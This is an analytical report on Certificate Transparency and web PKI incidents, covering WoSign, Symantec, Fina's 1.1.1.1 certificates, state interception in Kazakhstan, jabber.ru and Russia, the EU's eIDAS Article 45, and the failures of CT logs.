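This was strong circumstantial evidence, but WoSign maintained that it had issued most of the certificates properly in 2015. Six of them contained better evidence because they were EV certificates and so came with SCTs. A CA can embed an SCT only after a log has signed it, so the finished certificate must be later than the SCT's timestamp. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists one for my.xbniao.com with a start date of 20 December and an SCT from 18 January. Across the six, the gap between the two dates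 ranged from 10 to 28 days. In WoSign's nearly 900 other EV certificates with SCTs, it was never more than 51 hours.

The SCTs therefore proved that six certificates had false dates, assuming that the logs' clocks were right. Three of the six had SCTs from 31 December 2015, when SHA-1 was still allowed, so the SCTs proved a breach of the ban for only three certificates. For the rest, Mozilla relied on the pattern. WoSign at first blamed delays and a software bug for the six, but later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), a trade association of CAs.

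Mozilla and Google each decided to stop trusting new certificates from WoSign and from StartCom, which WoSign had bought without telling them. Israeli company records, which a lawyer read for Mozilla, proved the purchase. Mozilla proposed to tell new certificates from old by their start date, the field WoSign had falsified, and threatened permanent removal if it caught either company backdating again. Google (2016) continued to trust older certificates only if they met Chrome's CT policy or belonged to certain known customers. For certificates with SCTs, this gave Chrome a second date that WoSign had not chosen. As Ristic (2017) pointed out, nobody could verify a certificate's dates without widespread public logging, and many sites with older WoSign and StartCom certificates were disrupted.

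### Browser makers as judges

Google was unusually well placed to act in the Symantec case. It read the logs closely enough to find the certificate within days, and because it owned google.com, it knew immediately that the certificate was false. It also controlled Chrome, so it could make Symantec's certificates useless to the customers who paid for them. ICANN could recognise a false certificate for example.com and Ayer could find one, but neither could do more than report it. Industry rules required Symantec to begin an investigation within 24 hours of Ayer's report, but only a root programme could threaten its business.

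Publication alone would not have been enough. Symantec's 2015 audit reports were also public, and they disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that staff had failed to review system logs. Mozilla received the reports without objecting, and later conceded that it could not reasonably punish Symantec just for problems it had let pass. An auditor's reservation can be harder to assess than a suspect certificate, because the domain owner can say whether it ordered the certificate.

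Some website owners thought Google had too much power. On Google's forum, one accused the company of bullying and of hurting thousands of innocent sites to punish the firm that had sold them certificates. Another replied that those sites should blame Symantec. On the Let's Encrypt forum, a user in a discussion started by sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove* wondered whether Google's motive was that it was starting its own CA. The final plan did little to remove this suspicion, because it exempted a small number of CAs that other companies ran independently under Symantec's roots. By April 2017, Symantec's main programme for such CAs had only two members left, Google and Apple. The exemption was reasonable because both companies ran their own audited systems, but Google still had an interest in the case it was deciding.

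The main defence of the arrangement is that nobody had to trust Google's account of the logs. In October 2015 Google sent its findings to other root programmes so they could check them independently. Opera, which had been a victim, decided not to override the root programmes it relied on, but kept the option open. Mozilla investigated Symantec separately and dropped two allegations for lack of evidence.

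Symantec's competitors could be checked in the same way. Rowley (2017) told the CA/Browser Forum in *Test Certificates* that, after Ayer's post, DigiCert had searched the logs and disclosed improperly issued test certificates under its own root. Rowley also circulated a count of other CAs' test certificates, but withdrew it almost immediately because the rules allowed some of those certificates.

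This defence works well for the certificates in the logs. It is weaker for the 30,000, where the case depended on audits and Symantec's answers. It also does not settle how harsh a penalty should be. The root programmes were less separate than they looked. Ryan Sleevi, the Google engineer who announced the proposal against Symantec, was one of the four people who signed Mozilla's report on WoSign.

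Google's proposal was the starting point for the 2017 negotiations. That July, Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation and posted as Gerv (2017), asked Mozilla's community whether to accept Google's date for removing Symantec or set an earlier one. Firefox users would have encountered the broken websites before anyone else if Mozilla had moved first, and Markham made Google's date the default. Mozilla later planned its two removal steps for May and October 2018, within weeks of Chrome's.

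## The 1.1.1.1 certificates: entries that went unnoticed

Google found Symantec's google.com precertificate in the logs within four days. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, took more than 18 months to notice false certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of its best-known addresses. Few companies were better equipped to notice them, since Cloudflare runs CT logs and offers its customers a monitoring service.

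Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at the address 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use it to look up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. A device that encrypts its queries first checks the resolver's certificate. The certificate has to contain the address 1.1.1.1, because the device can't look up the resolver's name until it has reached a resolver.

### Twelve certificates in 18 months

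Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The dates below come from Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

| Valid from | Revoked | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | 18 February 2024 | About half an hour |
| 25 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 42 days |
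| 4 October 2024 | 4 October 2024 | About a minute |
| 4 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 33 days |
| 15 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 22 days |
| 2 November 2024 | 2 November 2024 | 3 minutes |
| 5 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | About a minute |
| 24 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 102 days |
| 28 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 19 days |
| 18 July 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 4 minutes |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 48 days |
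| 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 days |

Allowing for overlaps, at least one of these certificates was usable for about 144 days in total.

The timeline shows when each certificate's validity began, not when it was logged. Given the usual merge delay, each entry was probably public within about a day of the first date in its row.

Fina's explanation was much like Symantec's. Writing for the company in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic said that staff had made the certificates to test its live system and had entered the address by mistake. Fina's rules had allowed such tests since 2019. Its internal checks sampled only customers' certificates, and it had no working software to check certificates for errors before issuing them. Perincic partly blamed high staff turnover.

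### Three days in September

The first public report was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, two people reported the certificates through Cloudflare's channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both reports. Zhang (2025) posted *Incident Report* to Mozilla's public security mailing list on 3 September, listing three of the certificates and noting that they were still valid. Cloudflare's team noticed a mailing-list report that morning and declared an incident 69 minutes later.

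After another 15 minutes, the team had found nine of the twelve certificates using crt.sh, a free search site that the CA Sectigo runs. DigiNotar's investigators could never compile a full list of false certificates, even with access to the company's servers.

Within about a day of starting to look, people had also found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Fina's first report mentioned none of these. Its full report added the 2.2.2.2 certificate, bringing the total to 13. It also gave the source of the disclosure as "Self Reported", although Microsoft and Cloudflare had both contacted Fina before it acted.

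### What an attacker would have needed

To impersonate 1.1.1.1 with one of these certificates, an attacker also needed its private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic.

Microsoft's root programme included Fina, so Windows and programs that use its list of CAs, such as the Edge browser, trusted the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default. Mozilla therefore could not withdraw trust, as it had from Symantec, and could only encourage Fina to file an incident report. Microsoft told Cloudflare on the evening of 3 September that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

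An attacker could have intercepted the traffic by controlling part of its route, such as a public Wi-Fi network, or by diverting it from elsewhere with false routing announcements. Cloudflare searched past routing announcements for 1.1.1.1 and found no sign of diversion. It has no reliable way to detect interception by someone who controlled part of the route, so its statement that it has seen no evidence of misuse is only mildly reassuring.

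Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them before revoking the certificates, but Cloudflare could not verify this. A certificate contains only the public key, so a log entry doesn't show who holds the private key or how many copies exist. An outsider can't inspect a destroyed key either, and any record of the destruction would have come from Fina. Cloudflare therefore had to assume that an attacker might have a key.

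The discovery of the certificates was partly luck. Browsers generally require SCTs, but most DNS software doesn't, so an unlogged certificate for 1.1.1.1 would have worked as well against many of the resolver's users. Fina happened to log these twelve. Fina's reply to Cloudflare described their publication as a result of its error, and Cloudflare responded that publishing them was not a mistake. Perincic later disclosed that 33 valid Fina certificates, of a special type for payment services, were not in the logs. A search of the logs therefore can't rule out further certificates for 1.1.1.1.

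Chrome's 2026 logging rule does not cover Fina, which is outside Chrome's root programme. Cloudflare urged the root programmes that trust Fina to consider a similar requirement.

### Why Cloudflare's monitoring missed them

Cloudflare gives three reasons for missing the entries. Its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, staff could not have kept up with the alerts, because Cloudflare had so many names and certificates and such poor filters. And because there were so many alerts, the company had not turned them on for all of its domains.

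Cloudflare promised to extend the alerts to the missing domains and to 1.1.1.1, to handle outside reports better, and to work on getting DNS software to require logging. It also planned to add a search page for its own copy of the log data to Radar, its public site for internet statistics. Radar had gained charts of certificate trends in early August (Cloudflare, 2025), about three weeks before Fina issued the last of the twelve certificates.

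Cloudflare's customers had the same problem with alerts. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that more than 650,000 domains use the service, which sent an email for every new certificate. Cloudflare had itself obtained many of these certificates for the customer, and some renewed as often as six times a year. One customer turned the alerts off on all their sites and wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

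The new version, which Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 13 August 2026, leaves out the certificates that Cloudflare obtained. When Cloudflare orders a certificate, it generates a new key pair and stores a hash of the public key. The monitor later hashes the public key in the log entry and sends no email if the two hashes match. The public key works for this because it exists before anything reaches a log and is the same in the precertificate and the final certificate. But the filter relies on Cloudflare's ordering system, so it would also hide a certificate that an intruder ordered through that system.

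*silentct* (Dahlberg, 2025) describes a similar tool that website owners can run themselves. Each server publishes a list of the certificates it has requested, and the monitor reports only certificates missing from these lists. Dahlberg's main difficulty so far has been that logs limit how fast anyone can download entries.

Filters help only people who have switched on monitoring. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* says that alerts are off by default.

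### How much the monitors themselves miss

An owner who reads every alert still depends on the monitor to find every certificate, because few owners can search the logs themselves. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated that reading even the smallest sufficient set of logs meant downloading about 28 gigabytes a day in 2018. Ayer writes in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* that SSLMate's database of log contents is now 51 terabytes.

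Li's team tested five search services on the 1,000 most popular websites and on 5,000 less popular ones. Nobody has a complete list of a domain's certificates, so the researchers combined the results of all five services and counted the certificates each one lacked. This method can't detect a certificate that all five missed. On 27 October 2018, the combined list for the top 1,000 sites contained 382,051 certificates.

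In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison every day for 52 days, with six services and about 4,000 domains. They collected the data from January to March 2020 and found 964,050 certificates.

| Service | Missing on the day of Li's test, top 1,000 sites | Missing at some point in Sun's test | Missing throughout Sun's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
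| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Entrust | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

These figures are historical. Google and Entrust have since closed their search services, and Facebook changed its system after the researchers reported a fault. The large percentages also come mainly from popular sites with hundreds or thousands of certificates. For sites outside the top 5,000, Li and colleagues found that crt.sh and Censys missed no more than 1%.

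The figures for SSLMate are also disputed. In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked a CT mailing list whether there was a remedy for the gaps, and Ayer replied that Li's team had read only the first page of longer results. According to Ayer, the team had also counted precertificates as missing when SSLMate had returned the matching final certificates, and could not produce any browser-acceptable certificate that SSLMate actually lacked. Ayer has a business to defend, but Sun's results, from a team that included Li, support much of this. SSLMate eventually returned every certificate, and about four-fifths of its gaps came with an error message, so an owner could see that the search had failed.

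Some faults at other services gave no such warning, and an attacker could have exploited them. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBoOK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for "www.facebook.com". Facebook's service lost certificates between pages of results.

Sun and colleagues found that logs usually published a new entry within minutes, but search services took longer to show it. Nearly all the late certificates appeared within two days at SSLMate and Google, six days at crt.sh and 15 days at Censys. At Entrust, some took 51 days.

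A monitor is hard to hold responsible for an alert it never sent. In the discussion that Kimura started, Matt Palmer argued that customers should rely on their contracts, and that those whose contracts don't promise complete results have no grounds for complaint. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes a technical alternative, in which receipts can be used to test afterwards whether a monitor did its job. Owners could then check a monitor at random or have several monitors check each other. Sun's team proposed independent "watchers" that would regularly compare the monitors' results, as their own experiment did.

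### Who reads a public log

The entries were on crt.sh, but nobody at Cloudflare had looked for them, so better search services would not have helped much. Cloudflare owned 1.1.1.1 and had the strongest motive to look, but it had a very large number of names to watch. Microsoft could have blocked the certificates at any time, but it acted only after Cloudflare contacted it. The people at risk were ordinary users of the resolver, who had no reason to know that the logs existed.

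That left volunteers, who could recognise these certificates as false because 1.1.1.1 is famous and obviously not Croatian. A stranger is much less likely to notice a false certificate for an obscure company, and the certificates used in the jabber.ru wiretap also went unread. But some errors are visible without knowing who owns an address. One volunteer found the private addresses and malformed names with a single search of Fina's certificates, and a root programme could run the same search on every CA it trusts.

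Five of the twelve certificates were valid for about half an hour or less, which is too short for a monitor to help much in stopping an attack, but they would still have been useful as warnings. Fina revoked the first one within the hour and did not issue another for seven months. If somebody had asked about that first entry in February 2024, Fina might have stopped its tests before it issued the certificates that stayed valid for weeks.

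Shorter certificate lifetimes will limit the damage from entries that nobody reads. All twelve certificates were valid for a year. Under the 47-day limit due in 2029, the one from 24 May 2025 would have expired around 10 July, eight weeks before anyone reported it. But more frequent renewals will also add routine entries for owners and their monitors to sort through.

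## Governments: Kazakhstan, the jabber.ru wiretap and Russia's national system

Fina's false certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in public logs. A government that wants to read encrypted traffic can use certificates that the logging rules don't cover, as Kazakhstan did. It can also use logged certificates and hope that nobody looks, as may have happened with the chat service jabber.ru in Germany. Or it can have its own CA and a domestic browser with its own list of logs, as Russia does. Logging makes exposure more likely, but it doesn't stop interception by a state that controls the network or the list of trusted logs.

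### Kazakhstan's root certificate

A root certificate contains a CA's own public key. A device that trusts it accepts any certificate the CA signs, for any website.

In November 2015, Kazakhstan changed its communications law to require internet providers to adopt a "national security certificate", which would let the government decrypt traffic to and from other countries. It also asked Mozilla to trust its root certificate. Mozilla refused in 2016 because the certificate authority lacked the required audits and there was evidence of interception, a Mozilla spokesperson later told the press freedom group CPJ. After several organisations sued, the government dropped the plan.

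Kazakhstan tried again to intercept HTTPS traffic on 17 July 2019. Internet providers texted customers telling them to install a root certificate called Qaznet Trust Network on every device. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) measured the interception that followed.

At the start of a secure connection, a browser normally sends the name of the website unencrypted. The Kazakh system checked this name and, if the site was on its list, answered in the site's place with a certificate signed under the new root. It did the same for connections coming into the country, so the researchers could test it from North America by contacting ordinary servers in Kazakhstan and asking them for facebook.com or google.com.

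The researchers tried to connect to 6,736 servers. From North America, 459 connections (7%) returned a false certificate, compared with 1,598 (24%) from a rented server inside Kazakhstan. These figures show how much of the network the system covered, but not how many people it affected, and the websites the researchers contacted could not provide a number of users.

The researchers located the system by sending packets that expired after a set number of steps through the network and noting how far a packet had to travel to trigger a false certificate. Almost all the false certificates came from the same small part of the network of Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider.

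Of the 10,000 most popular domains, 37 triggered the system. Google owned 20, and Facebook and the Russian company Mail.Ru owned seven each. Providers had told customers that the certificate would protect them from fraud, hacking and illegal content. Surveillance is a much more plausible purpose, which Sundara Raman and colleagues inferred from the number of social media and messaging sites on the list.

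Nobody had to install the root certificate, but most of the targeted sites tell browsers not to let users click past a certificate warning, so people who refused it could not open those sites when the system intercepted their connection. The interception ran on and off for 21 days and stopped on 7 August. The government called it a successful pilot that it might repeat, according to the digital rights group EFF.

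Certificate Transparency could not help, because its rules don't cover a CA that the user has added by hand, and the logs would normally have rejected the false certificates. The interception was discovered because a Firefox user reported the providers' instructions to Mozilla and researchers then measured the network.

Chrome and Firefox blocked the Kazakh root on 21 August, two weeks after the interception had stopped, and Apple blocked it too. The browsers then rejected the root even if the user had installed it. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explains that Chrome normally trusts roots added by hand so that developers can test websites and companies can inspect traffic on their own networks, but that this does not justify intercepting traffic on the public internet. Overriding a user's decision is a drastic step for a browser maker, but Mozilla's *Protecting our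 Users in Kazakhstan* defends it on the ground that people had no meaningful choice about installing the root.

In December 2020, providers told customers to install a new root. This time Microsoft joined the other three companies in blocking it (Erwin and Wilson, 2020, *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*). The government then generated another version, which Mozilla had to block separately (Wilson, *Add another regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL*).

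Interception has continued on a smaller scale. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, based on volunteers' tests from 2021 to 2024, reports false certificates from four state roots on at least 19 networks. The 14 affected domains were mostly Russian and Kyrgyz news sites, plus a few others such as Pinterest. All four roots are on Mozilla's block list, so Firefox users see an error instead of the site. The system now censors these sites for them but doesn't expose what they read.

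### The jabber.ru wiretap

On 16 October 2023, an administrator of jabber.ru, the largest Russian service using the XMPP chat protocol, connected to it and saw a message that its certificate had expired. But the certificates on the server were all up to date.

*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) describes the investigation that followed. The service rented servers in Germany from two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode. Someone had placed a machine in front of these servers. It answered chat connections with its own certificates, decrypted the messages and passed them on, but let other kinds of connection through untouched. The investigators found no sign of a break-in on the servers.

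Let's Encrypt issued the certificates and had no obvious reason to refuse the requests. It typically checks that an applicant controls a domain by contacting the server at the domain's address and looking for an agreed reply. An attacker who controls the network in front of that server can send the reply instead.

The first of these six certificates dated from 18 April 2023. Two more followed on 25 April and another two on 18 July, when the Hetzner server lost its network connection for 19 seconds at about the time the new certificates appeared. The July certificates were due to expire on 16 October. Three days before that, whoever ran the interception obtained a replacement for the service's other domain, xmpp.ru, but not for jabber.ru.

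An outside scanner had recorded one of the false certificates in use on 21 July, so ValdikSS could confirm 90 days of interception, up to 19 October. If the interception began with the first certificate, it lasted six months. During the interception, the attacker could read messages that had no further encryption, download stored message histories and send messages in users' names.

ValdikSS and the service's operators inferred that German police had ordered the two companies to set up a lawful wiretap. They considered a break-in at both companies much less likely, but could not rule it out. Their inference is reasonable, because the attacker had changed the network setup for the same customer at two separate companies, but nobody has confirmed it. Neither the companies nor the German authorities had answered The Record's questions when it published *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging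 service blown by expired TLS certificate*. According to the article, jabber.ru had moved its servers to Germany because it feared surveillance in Russia.

All six certificates were in the public logs, but the investigators found them on crt.sh only after one had expired and exposed the operation. A monitor could have alerted the operators in April, as soon as it read the first entry. The operators would have known that they had not ordered the certificate, although the alert would not have shown who had.

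A more careful attacker might have avoided the logs altogether, because most chat programs, like most DNS software, don't check for SCTs. In the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, one user suggested that a government could force a CA or a log to keep a certificate secret. Another replied that this would be too conspicuous, since for a browser to accept the certificate, at least two log operators would have to break their promises to publish it. A third pointed out that the jabber.ru attacker didn't need a browser to accept the certificate.

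Landau (2023) also worried about that last point in *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, noting that some CAs would sell an unlogged certificate on request without breaking any rule. Chrome's 2026 policy has since banned this for the CAs in its root programme. A CA that gave in to a government order could still break the policy, and most chat programs would accept the unlogged certificate.

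Landau had earlier written a standard that could probably have prevented the attack. It lets a domain's owner publish a DNS record naming the one account at one CA that may obtain certificates for the domain. With such a record in place, the attacker would have needed the secret key to jabber.ru's account at Let's Encrypt as well as control of the network. But the record's protection depends on the security of the DNS. The owner has to sign the record, and a government could order the company that manages the domain to replace the signing keys.

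### Russia's own authority and logs

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western CAs began to drop Russian customers under sanctions. In March, the Russian government launched its own CA through Gosuslugi, its portal for public services. Chrome, Firefox and Safari don't trust this CA, but Yandex Browser does, and it had over 22% of the Russian market by early 2025.

Yandex limited its trust in the CA. Yandex's *National certification authority certificates* explains that the browser at first accepted the state's certificates only for domains on a public list. For certificates issued after 19 May 2022, it relies on public logs instead. Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy*, an undated page of the browser's documentation, sets rules for these logs that closely resemble Chrome's.

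| Rule | Chrome | Yandex Browser, for the state CA |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Merkle tree, under RFC 6962 or a newer design | Merkle tree, under RFC 6962 |
| Contents | Log may only grow and must look the same to everyone | The same |
| Availability | Google measures it | Yandex measures it and requires 99% |
| Test certificates | Logs accept a Google root | Logs accept a Yandex root |
| Independence of operators | Operators declare it when they apply | The same |
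| Removing a log | Google decides, at any time and for any reason | Yandex decides, at any time, if a log breaks the rules |
| SCTs required | From two logs with different operators, or three logs for longer-lived certificates | From Yandex's own log, with a second log to become compulsory "soon" |

The main technical difference, shown in the last row, is that the current rule accepts a single SCT from Yandex's log, so nobody outside Yandex has to vouch that a certificate is public. Until 2022, Chrome also required an SCT from one of Google's own logs, but always alongside one from another operator. Yandex's planned rule would resemble Chrome's older one. For certificates from other CAs, Yandex follows Google's policy.

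The larger difference is that the CA, the browser and the required log are all subject to Russian law. If the state wanted to read Gmail, it could have its CA sign a false certificate for Google and order Yandex to return an SCT without adding the entry to the log. Yandex Browser would accept the certificate if, like other browsers, it checks the SCT without asking for an inclusion proof. Anyone who saved the certificate and its SCT could later show that Yandex had not logged the certificate as promised, but Yandex would decide whether to remove the log from its list.

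Yandex assures its users that the state's certificates can't be used to decrypt traffic. This is true of a certificate issued properly to a website, because the CA never learns the site's private key. But the CA could issue a second certificate for the same site with a key that the state holds.

Chrome's system has a milder form of the same weakness. Google runs a CA, a browser and logs, and Chrome requires logs from different operators but not from different countries, so two American logs can be enough. But a certificate that works in Chrome usually has to work in Safari and Firefox too, and monitors in many countries read the same logs. A split view would be harder to hide from them, and a quorum of witnesses in several jurisdictions would make it even harder.

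Russia also has the means to divert traffic. In *The Threat of State-Level Surveillance Using HTTPS Interception*, Dirksen (2025) argues that interception requires control of a network, a CA and a browser, and that Russia has all three. Since 2019, Russian law has required internet providers to install government equipment that can inspect and reroute traffic. According to Human Rights Watch, seven providers with ties to the state hold more than half of Russia's internet addresses. A group of Russian investors bought Yandex from its Dutch owner in 2024. Dirksen infers from this that the state controls Yandex's browser, which is an assumption, though Yandex could hardly refuse a lawful order.

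Dirksen looked for signs of interception by requesting about 1.6 million domains from Russia and from Germany, with both Chrome and Yandex Browser. In the most suspicious cases, 89 from Russia and 55 from Germany, the two browsers reached the same address but received certificates from different CAs. Dirksen describes the Russian number of anomalies as almost four times the German one, but these figures don't support that.

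In one case, an insurance company's site gave Yandex Browser a state certificate and gave Chrome one from GlobalSign. The site most likely gave each browser a certificate it would accept, although Dirksen could not work out how the server told them apart. The study found no specific attack, but it used only one connection in Russia, which a government intercepting selected people would probably not have targeted.

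### Sanctions and the banks' search for a certificate

For four years, few sites used the state CA. Dirksen's crawl from Russia found about a million valid sets of certificates with each browser, and fewer than 650 came from the state CA. Most of the large banks had moved to GlobalSign in 2022.

In June 2026, GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* reports that GlobalSign soon added to its revocation list more than 300 domains belonging to 44 companies, including the oil company Rosneft and Gazprombank. CNews' *Рунету объявили войну. Начались массовые отзывы цифровых сертификатов у российских сайтов* (2026) linked these revocations to new rules from the CA/Browser Forum. Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reports that a further round in November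 threatened dozens of organisations on EU and US sanctions lists.

Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) follows the banks from GlobalSign to HARICA, a CA run by Greek universities. HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates, arguing that it had checked only who controlled each domain and was not competent to decide whether the owner was under sanctions. On 27 July, the Greek body that supervises such CAs appeared to confirm that the certificates had been revoked, and it referred the case to the national sanctions unit. Within days, the banks had moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese CA.

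On 31 July, seven banks, among them Sber and VTB, were still using TrustAsia's certificates. By 3 August, they had switched at least some of their sites to the state CA, as Alfa-Bank had done the week before. Mediazona gives no reason for the switch to the state CA. T-Bank switched its older address, tinkoff.ru, but kept a Let's Encrypt certificate on its main one.

Foreign CAs have revoked 10,974 certificates of Russian companies since July, according to CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026). Kommersant's *Отзывы SSL-сертификатов распространились на сайты российских компаний в СНГ* (2026) counts 220 such revocations between 1 June and 24 November for Russian companies' sites on domains in eight neighbouring countries.

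None of these certificates had to be false. Logging does not protect a website that CAs refuse to issue certificates to. The Russian state built a system it could use for surveillance, and foreign governments' sanctions then gave Russian banks a strong reason to adopt it.

By August, bank sites and tax services were failing to open on devices without the state's certificates, according to CNews' *Кошельку будет очень больно* (2026). The digital ministry recommends either installing its root certificate or using Yandex Browser, which includes it. Installing the root in Chrome could be riskier, because Chrome does not require SCTs for certificates from a root the user has added, while Yandex Browser requires them from the state CA.

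Browser makers blocked the Kazakh root after researchers caught it being used to intercept traffic. They could block the Russian root too, but Dirksen found no proof that it had been used this way, and blocking it would cut people off from their banks.

### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The European Union's regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, limits browser makers' freedom to refuse CAs that member states have approved. It also covers the "qualified" certificates that DigiNotar used to sell. Each member state supervises its own qualified CAs and publishes a list of them.

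In June 2021, the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which identify the person or company behind a site as well as its domain. Browsers would also have to display that identity in a user-friendly way. Chrome and Firefox had stopped showing company names prominently in the address bar in 2019.

Supporters of the proposal argued that people should be able to see whom they are dealing with online, and that qualified CAs already undergo regular audits and state supervision. They also objected that a few companies, most of them American, could shut a European CA out of the market under the companies' own rules. Some of Symantec's customers had made a similar complaint about Google.

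Several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023, and Mozilla campaigned against it with other technology companies. One bad CA approved by one government would have put users throughout the EU at risk, and browser makers could not have removed it on their own judgement. The draft also barred browser makers from imposing requirements beyond those in EU law, and the critics feared that this would stop them from requiring SCTs.

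The Commission replied that the rule was about displaying identity and would not let governments intercept traffic. Critics answered that this should then be written into the text.

The final version, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, took effect in May 2024 and met some of the critics' demands. Article 45 still requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and rules out further mandatory requirements. But under the preamble, browser makers remain free to protect web traffic and verify domains with whatever technology they think best. This supports the view that they can keep requiring SCTs for the certificate that secures a connection. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it does not bind them as an article does.

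European technical standards offer a way to satisfy both sides. A website can secure its connection with an ordinary certificate, which must meet the browser's rules, and use a separate qualified certificate only to show its owner's identity. A CA that issued a false qualified certificate could mislead people about who owned a site, but nobody could use that certificate alone to intercept their traffic.

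Article 45a covers emergencies. A browser maker may act against one or more certificates if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner. The supervisor then investigates and, if it decides the certificate should keep its qualified status, asks the browser maker to lift the measure.

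DigiNotar would almost certainly have met this test, because attackers were already using its false certificates. Symantec's case would have been harder, because nobody had shown that most of the 30,000 disputed certificates were false. If those had been qualified certificates, a national supervisor could have asked Google to restore trust in them.

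## When the logs themselves failed

Outsiders could look up the false certificates for google.com, 1.1.1.1 and jabber.ru because the logs had published them as promised. Logs sometimes fail to do this. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log never added a certificate after issuing an SCT for it | 6 | 6 |
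| Log added certificates after the merge delay had passed | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Log signed checkpoints that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| Log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise of the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all the failures had ordinary causes. The merge delay caused, or probably caused, ten of them, because a log that issues SCTs before adding the certificates can fall behind or lose some. Six came from unsuitable data storage, mainly conventional databases. Ayer attributes two to configuration mistakes, two to cosmic rays, and one each to manual administration, a lack of resources and a break-in.

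### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The monitor had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and rebuilt the tree, but the root it computed differed from the one in the log's checkpoint. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, a certificate whose hash was not in the log's tree.

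DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the checkpoint. Ayer tried flipping each of the hash's 256 bits in turn and found the wrong one at the end of the first byte, where 10110111 had become 10110110. If someone had altered the certificate, its hash would almost certainly have differed in many bits, so a single wrong bit is strong evidence of a hardware fault.

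The log could not recover. In a message to the CT mailing list, Ayer recalled an earlier mismatch in another log, Nimbus 2018, which its operator fixed by correcting the entries it handed out. To fix this log the same way, DigiCert would have needed an entry that produced the wrong hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. DigiCert also couldn't sign a corrected checkpoint for the same number of entries, because that would have contradicted the one it had already published.

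The monitor caught the error because it downloaded every entry and recalculated the hashes itself. A consistency proof would not have caught it, because such a proof uses only hashes from the tree, and the tree had grown properly on top of the wrong hash. An inclusion proof for that one certificate would have failed, but somebody would have had to ask for it.

### The key that may have been stolen

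On 3 May 2020, DigiCert discovered that someone had broken in the evening before to the servers behind Log Server 2, one of its older logs. Rowley (2020) explained in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the intruder had used a newly disclosed flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers remotely. When DigiCert set up the log, its hosting company offered no private network, so the Salt control server was exposed to the internet.

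The intruder could have requested the log's private key from that server. Rowley doubted this had happened, because the intruder was running other services on the machines and did not seem to realise the key was accessible. But DigiCert had no proof either way and decided to assume the key had been taken.

Merkle proofs can't detect a stolen key, because a thief's signatures are as valid as the operator's, but they did limit how much was in doubt after the break-in at DigiCert. DigiCert identified the last good checkpoint from before the break-in, and any certificate with an inclusion proof against that checkpoint was already in the log by then. DigiNotar had no such way to separate its good certificates from its bad ones.

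Chrome retired the log. Its existing SCTs still counted, but each certificate also needed at least one SCT from a currently accepted log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained for Chrome that cancelling the SCTs would have made millions of certificates fail. A reader asked why Chrome would still count SCTs from the roughly 24 hours between the break-in and the log's shutdown. O'Brien replied that an earlier cut-off would not have made users safer, since every certificate would need an SCT from an accepted log anyway.

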